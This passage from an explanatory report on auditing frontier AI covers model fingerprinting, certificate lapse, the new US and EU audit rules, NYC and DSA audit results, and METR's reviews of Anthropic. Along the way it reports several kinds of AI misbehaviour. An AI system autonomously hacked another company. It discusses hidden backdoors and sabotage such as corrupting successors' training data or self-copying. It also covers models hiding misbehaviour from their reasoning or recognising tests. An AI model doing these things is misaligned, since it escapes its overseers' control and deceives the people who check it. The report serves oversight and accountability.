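The comparison becomes much more sensitive if Fernhill shares its seed. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and the seed is the starting value used to generate the random numbers. With the seed, the auditor can rerun the same prompts on the audited copy and should get nearly the same text. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Their method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It requires no extra computing from the provider, but the auditor has to run the model.

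### When a certificate should lapse

Suppose the auditor issues Fernhill a certificate for the refund agent. It lists the hashes of the weights and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), along with the agent's tools and their spending limits. It also reports the agent's score on the refund test and the bare model's score on a biology test with all filters off. Later changes affect these two results differently.

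| Change after the audit | Would the listed details reveal it? | Refund test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill trains the model further | Yes | Void | Void |
| Fernhill compresses the weights | Yes | Void until retested | Void until retested |
| Fernhill rewrites the system prompt | Yes | Void | Stands |
| A shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 | Yes | Void | Stands |
| Fernhill loosens a filter | No | Void | Stands |
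| The payment company changes how its refund tool works | No | Void | Stands |
| Fernhill moves the model to different chips | No | Stands after a spot check | Stands after a spot check |
| Customers discover a new trick | No | Out of date | Stands |

An auditor may need to retest a model after it is compressed, though companies may object that it is in some sense the same model. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the compressed model also had less room for text. Moving a model to different chips is less worrying. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which one unchanged model gave 80 different outputs to the same input over 1,000 runs, so a spot check should allow for small differences.

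A hash doesn't distinguish a trivial edit from an important one. Correcting a comma in Fernhill's system prompt changes the hash as completely as rewriting the whole prompt would. Fernhill and the auditor could agree on a template with blanks for details such as the shop's name and opening hours, and hash only the template. Any other edit should suspend the refund result until the auditor has reviewed the change, because deleting "not" from "do not refund without a receipt" would reverse the instruction.

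The certificate should also cover the filters and the settings for choosing tokens. Song's commitment includes the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens, so a change to any of these requires a new identifier. A certificate tied to the old identifier would not match the changed system, which is close to the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues want.

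A fingerprint would not reveal a change in the payment company's software or in customers' behaviour. The refund result therefore also needs an expiry date, and Fernhill should have to report changes in outside tools. At the higher AI Assurance Levels, continuous monitoring would detect some of these changes.

### Identity and good behaviour

These methods can confirm which model ran or whether someone followed a procedure, but not whether the model behaves well. Secure hardware will sign a high score even if the refund test contains only easy requests. If the audited agent pays one improper refund in every 50 conversations, a perfect match means customers are getting an agent with the same fault.

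Even an auditor with full access may be unable to find some faults. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a flaw that nobody can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover today's large language models, so it is a reason for caution rather than evidence that Fernhill 3 contains such a flaw.

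## What do the new laws and commitments ask auditors to confirm?

Most of the new laws and commitments concern compliance and controls, and none of the American ones requires an auditor to conclude that a model is safe. Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have an audit. California has passed two laws about auditors, Virginia is studying whether to license them, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor. In the EU, most companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems may check their own compliance.

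### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no similar audit duty in the laws of California or New York.

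Every year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section contains most of the developer's safety duties. The company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it annually. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and send the state its summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, such as how it protects its weights and how it sets danger thresholds, which the Act does not fix.

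An Illinois auditor could therefore confirm that Fernhill ran its biological-weapons test, if its framework promised one, and that its rule about copying weights worked. The audit would probably not cover the refund agent, because the framework only has to address catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. As in any compliance review, a company that promises little will find it easier to get a good report.

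A clause in the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could take the auditor beyond records and controls. If Fernhill announces that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider that announcement. But a statement does not break the rule if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The auditor can therefore ask what evidence Fernhill had at the time, which is much easier than finding out whether the statement is true.

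The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. An opinion might read: "Fernhill substantially complied with Section 10 in 2028, except that it published its report on version 3.4 nine days after releasing the model."

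The Act does not specify whether auditors must provide reasonable or limited assurance. "Substantially complied" sounds like reasonable assurance, but a reader can't be sure that the auditor did the work reasonable assurance requires. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which offer no guidance on checking a biological-weapons test of an AI model.

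The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes. The developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The Act does not mention sending prompts to the model, inspecting its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model, and a developer could argue that it means only documents. If it means only documents, an audit could meet the legal requirement with less access than AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

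The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The Act also gives officials access to the report on request, but with redactions, so they have no explicit right to see the full report.

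A bad report doesn't stop the company from releasing a model, and the Act sets no penalty for getting a bad report. But the attorney general can seek a penalty for some of the failures a report might describe, including not following the company's own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

These penalties are small for the companies involved. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a penalty of at most $1 million, and Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least that much. Damage to the developer's reputation might be a stronger reason to comply.

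### California and Virginia

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. They regulate auditors without requiring any AI company to hire one.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" after 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for compliance with state law. An accountant who examined Fernhill's controls for that purpose would have to register, but a laboratory that only measured how often the refund agent fails might not have to.

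To register, an auditor files its business details, any certifications, the California laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. The description must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills as a group and bars auditors from reviewing their own work, but it does not set an exam or a minimum amount of experience. The state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

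AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, though it gives them no right of access. They must also say whether the client followed its own safety protocols, if the audit covers them. Each report ends with a signed statement that the auditor conducted the audit according to the law. That statement is about the auditor's work, so a company could not honestly present it as a certificate for its AI. The auditor gives the report to the client, which does not have to publish it.

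Under AB 1405, a bad finding has no direct consequences for the client. The public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

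SB 813 creates a more selective status for auditors. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these are auditors with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". This comes closer to addressing danger than AB 1405 does. But the criteria will describe what makes a good auditor without setting an acceptable level of risk, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

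An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. One would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the other whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

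A designated organisation must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but does not have to publish its findings about particular systems. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies some reason to commission an audit voluntarily.

Virginia has not yet defined an auditor's task. Its law, HB 797, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing for auditors and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition advised on or testified about the Illinois and California bills, so it is not a neutral observer.

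### The White House accord

Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI system acting autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the breach set off the latest push for safety measures.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four parts as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls should track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding",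 but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports these dates:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch how safe its models are |
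| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

Under these deadlines, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls, so the auditor may have no written criteria at the start. The company then writes the standards itself. Stan also points out that no deadline requires the auditor to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report in 2027 and still have met the deadline.

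The published commitments do not define a qualified auditor, guarantee access, set a level of assurance or require publication. Each company will have to settle these points in its contract with the auditor. Desai asks in her article on the accord who will audit the auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described it as "a start".

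The accord is separate from an executive order that Trump issued in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to models up to 30 days before release. Government testers might use that access to learn a lot about a model's abilities, but outsiders can't use their work as an audit unless the testers publish a conclusion about whether the model meets a stated criterion.

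### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping.

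For most high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does this check itself. It reviews its quality management system and technical documents, then signs a declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party assessment. A "notified body", an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. It must also assess AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices.

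A notified body that assesses a biometric system can have full access to the training and test data. If other methods prove insufficient, it can also ask for access to the model and its parameters. These rights are much clearer than the "materials" clause in Illinois. A bad finding also has a stronger effect, because a provider that needs a certificate can't legally sell the system without one. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

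These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules for general-purpose models are closer to Fernhill's situation. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of control. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, both the developer's own staff and qualified, independent outsiders test a model. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk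 is acceptable.

The code therefore calls for evidence about what a model can do, which brings it closer than any of the American instruments to Fernhill's claim about biological weapons. But the work it describes is evaluation, in which the outsiders run tests and the developer decides whether the results are acceptable under its own framework. The developer reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can then investigate. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

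### Proposals to block models

No US federal law requires audits of frontier developers. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any of the other proposals, and Duball reported in September that Trump opposed federal legislation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail an audit.

A law that let officials block a model's release would need much more precise criteria than the Illinois Act has. An Illinois auditor can report that a company complied except for one late document, and readers can decide how much that matters. An official who has to allow or forbid a release needs to know which failures justify forbidding it. The official also needs a rule for incomplete evidence, because if an auditor could not rule out a dangerous ability, the official might block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

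| Instrument | Who must be audited | What the auditor confirms | Direct effect of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Large frontier developers, annually from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | None, though the attorney general can pursue violations |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | None |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Left open | None |
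| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Left open | None |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Some biometric systems and regulated products | Compliance with the Act's requirements | The provider can't sell the system |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the safety chapter, with exceptions | What the model can do or tends to do | The developer must weigh it, and the Commission may act |
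| Anthropic's proposal | Frontier developers | Whether the model passes | The government could block the model |

### Who counts as a qualified auditor?

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A testing laboratory with ten such experts on staff would meet that part of the definition, but an accounting firm that once hired one of them for a short project might meet it too. The Act does not name anyone to approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

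The EU's code is more specific. Under it, evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and protect confidential information. But it doesn't provide for an accreditation body to check these things either. Notified bodies do need official approval, though for a different kind of assessment.

California may eventually fill part of this gap, but its criteria for verification organisations are due a year after the six companies in the accord must hire their auditors. Illinois audits can begin the day the criteria are due, and the registry may not open until a year later. Early contracts could therefore shape expectations about auditors' qualifications before any state has defined them.

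### Should legislators leave the criteria open?

The main argument for open criteria is that nobody yet knows the right ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" and finds little agreement about the key risks. A test that a legislature wrote into law in 2024 might be too easy to reveal anything about today's models, and developers could train their models to pass it. Open criteria let auditors adopt better methods without waiting for a new law, which is why California requires its agency to review its criteria for auditors regularly.

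Opponents of AB 1405 cited the same uncertainty. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed the bill. The head of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke for the bill at the hearing, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that business depends on and called the bill a good first step.

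Bennett's concern about quality is reasonable. If each auditor chooses its own criteria, a developer can look for one whose criteria it already meets, and readers can't compare two companies' reports. Accountants also can't give assurance against vague criteria, so a careful firm might turn down the work and leave it to less careful ones.

But if audits waited for agreed standards, developers would continue to release models without outside checks. Auditors would also learn less about which methods work, because they learn this partly by using them. California's requirement to disclose gaps in evidence and access would help readers judge even an imperfect audit.

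The argument about fast-changing technology is a good reason not to put a particular biology test into law. But the level of assurance, the auditor's right to question staff and the minimum qualifications for an audit team don't become obsolete with each new model, so the argument does little to justify leaving them out.

Suppose two firms audit Fernhill in 2028. One spends two weeks reading documents and reports that Fernhill substantially complied with its framework. The other interviews the engineers, reruns the biological-weapons test and discovers that Fernhill had tested the model without web search, although the framework required it. Both could argue that they met Illinois's requirements. Legislators could have ruled out the weaker audit without prescribing specific tests, by requiring reasonable assurance and guaranteeing auditors access to staff and models.

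## What have required audits and outside reviews achieved so far?

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, but two older laws have already produced results. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first required audits in 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has also carried out reviews at Anthropic. No law requires these reviews, but they come closest to what a frontier developer's auditor might do.

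### New York City's audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to sift CVs or score recorded interviews. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for racial and gender bias and publish the results. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) calls this the first legally mandated audit regime for algorithmic bias.

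The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share that the software puts through to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

A ratio of 1.0 means the software selected men and women at the same rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met the law's audit requirement and can keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

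The audit therefore certifies a calculation without showing that the software is fair. Software would score close to 1.0 if it picked applicants at random, or if it chose the best men and the worst women in equal numbers. An audit of race and gender also would not detect bias against older applicants.

The ratio can also mislead when the groups are small. If the software selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.6. If men and women had the same 40% chance of selection, a gap at least that wide would still occur by luck about half the time. With 100 men and 100 women, it would occur about once in 200 times.

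A fixed formula still has advantages. Groves and collaborators at Data & Society, a US research institute, interviewed at least 15 auditors and other experts in a project that ended in January 2024. They found that the law had given auditors a standard test. Auditors also said it had led some companies to adopt broader responsible practices. One interviewee saw the law as a poor but necessary first attempt that would precede better ones.

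Auditors' greatest difficulty was getting data. Early drafts of the law required the companies that build hiring software to have it audited, but the final version put that duty on the employers that use the software. Auditors may therefore need data that their client doesn't have.

Groves could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. Some of the others may have broken the law, but many could argue that it didn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or is the main reason for a decision, and an employer can say that its managers merely take the software's score into account. The published audits may also show better results than is typical, since an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to argue that the law doesn't apply.

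The interviews and the small number of audits suggest that the law created little auditing, but they don't establish Groves's conclusion that it failed to curb unjust hiring. To know whether hiring became fairer, someone would have to compare employers' decisions before and after the law took effect.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*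 (2026).

The department had particular trouble identifying breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department took in complaints inconsistently and checked the bias audits poorly. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

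Illinois avoids one of these problems by basing its audit duty on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer would find those harder to dispute than whether a manager or a program made a hiring decision. But Illinois will still need officials who notice when an audit is missing or poor.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets all its duties under the Act and must give a clear opinion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements.

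Some of these duties are fairly specific. For example, a platform must give users a way to report illegal content, and an auditor can test this by filing a report. Others are very broad, such as the requirement in Articles 34 and 35 that platforms assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from their algorithms.

In the first round of audits, which ended in November 2024, auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions to 18 of 19 services, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. So auditors were willing to criticise the companies that had hired them. The figure doesn't show how badly the services did, because it combines adverse opinions with qualified ones, which may concern a single, limited failure.

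The second round covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions. Faults in the ways of reporting illegal content and gaps in terms and conditions have also been common. An auditor can check both directly by using the reporting form and reading the terms.

The broad duties were harder to audit. KPMG found that platforms interpreted Articles 34 and 35 differently. Some risk assessments were very short and others very long, and some left out the likelihood and severity of each risk. An auditor can easily confirm that a risk assessment exists, but needs a standard to decide whether it is good enough.

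DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that, according to the first audit reports, some platforms defined their own compliance benchmarks. A platform that sets an easy benchmark can therefore pass while a stricter rival fails. The same can happen when reviewers judge AI developers against the developers' own safety frameworks.

Auditors sometimes gave no opinion. In one comparison, KPMG counted seven services under formal investigation by the European Commission. Auditors disclaimed an opinion on some of the duties of all seven, and on two services as a whole.

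Auditors normally disclaim an opinion because they lack evidence. Here the auditor might have known exactly what the platform did and still hesitated because the Commission had not yet decided whether it was illegal. The Commission could contradict a clean opinion a few months later, and an adverse opinion could be used against the client. This caution is understandable, but it left readers without an opinion on the duties where the regulator most doubted the platform's compliance. An auditor in Illinois might do the same if the attorney general were already investigating a developer.

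FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was investigating, rather than disclaiming an opinion on them. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X did this instead of working on FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, but other auditors may well have noticed that FTI was replaced after giving unfavourable findings.

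It is unclear how thoroughly auditors checked the algorithms themselves. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports on platforms' duties to restrict the profiling of minors, disclose how they recommend content, and limit advertising based on sensitive data. They write that little is known about how well current audits ensure compliance with such duties. To check the duty on minors, an auditor could read the platform's policy, or open accounts for invented teenagers and record which advertisements appear. Both methods could support an opinion that the platform complied, but only the second tests what the algorithm does.

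The audits could also verify the data that platforms publish about themselves. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a law review article on the reports of 19 services, describes long-standing calls for such checks. An auditor can verify this data, or a frontier developer's published test results, without deciding what counts as a systemic risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Frontier AI developers do most of the testing of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and finds that 68% were internal.

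METR has gone beyond testing to review Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argues in reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR reads a version with fewer redactions than the public one, or none, asks questions, and publishes its view of the main claims. In the earlier reviews, it rated the evidence for each claim separately from the reasoning, then stated whether it agreed with the claim.

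The first two reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might corrupt its successors' training data or copy itself to computers outside the company.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw Anthropic's full report, an internal critique of it and samples of test data. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities.

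The checklist led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A model under such pressure can learn to leave its misbehaviour out of its reasoning, as happened in Google's training run.

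METR also wanted to compare the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It interviewed only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown, although these estimates supported the argument that the new models were not dramatically more capable than earlier ones. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

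METR disputed more in its next review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of less serious misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, so they could have missed more. The same objections would apply to Fernhill's claim that its model has no hidden aims.

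METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. An auditor who saw only the final count would not have known about these changes. The five may have misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their minds.

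METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion too, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

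The one-line summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate but would have left out the most useful finding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that this conclusion does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

### Deeper access in 2026

In 2026, METR began to work inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run over those two months, of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In an "embedded" assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first one to March.

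METR's longest assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and sought to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

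METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

This uncertainty also makes compliance hard to judge. Suppose Fernhill's framework requires extra safeguards once its research reaches twice its earlier rate. Even with this clear criterion and eleven weeks inside the company, the auditor can't say whether Fernhill has reached the threshold, because the plausible estimates lie on both sides of it.

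METR reached a similar position on Anthropic's actual threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That finding would be hard to express as a clean or an adverse audit opinion, but it gave readers more information than a disclaimer of opinion would have.

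METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

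METR had much less access in its other work at Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but could not be certain.

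| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | Could check it for confidential information |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could redact or veto |
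| Research automation review, November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Access to the model, a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final text |

The table lists two reviews that Anthropic could veto. It never did, and the only redaction to either was a rephrased minor point. Even so, if a company advertised its model as "reviewed by METR", that could mean anything from METR reading one document to METR spending eleven weeks in the company's offices.

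The strength of these reviews is that METR could disagree with part of an argument and explain why. They also found errors that a compliance check might have missed, such as the changed survey answers. But none of this work is an audit in the accountants' sense, because nobody set a written standard beforehand for what counts as "very low" risk. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk was very low.

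### Whether companies act on the findings

Anthropic changed its reports after METR's comments. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for stronger responses across the industry. They collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and narrowed down the findings in stages.

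| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

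The researchers found no company response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that the study counted as getting no response. Suppose an outside tester reports that Fernhill's agent pays refunds to anyone who claims to own the shop. If Fernhill fixes the fault within a week but announces only that it has "improved refund security", the study would count this as no response. Companies may also keep quiet about a fix because describing it would help attackers.

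Evaluators may also drop a problem from their report if the company fixes it before publication. An earlier draft of METR's first review listed 23 issues, but the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. A study of published findings would miss these fixes.

But a company may credit an outside report for a change it had already planned, which would make the evaluation look more effective than it was. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm that a company acted, but much weaker evidence about how often companies do.

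The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and fix problems, and for someone to verify the results. Under the DSA, platforms already publish reports on how they have carried out their auditors' recommendations. An AI law could require Fernhill to answer every serious finding in writing within 30 days, with a remedy or a reason for not having one. Next year's auditor could then rerun the tester's refund trick and report whether it still worked.

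## Should an AI audit certify compliance or work like financial risk management?

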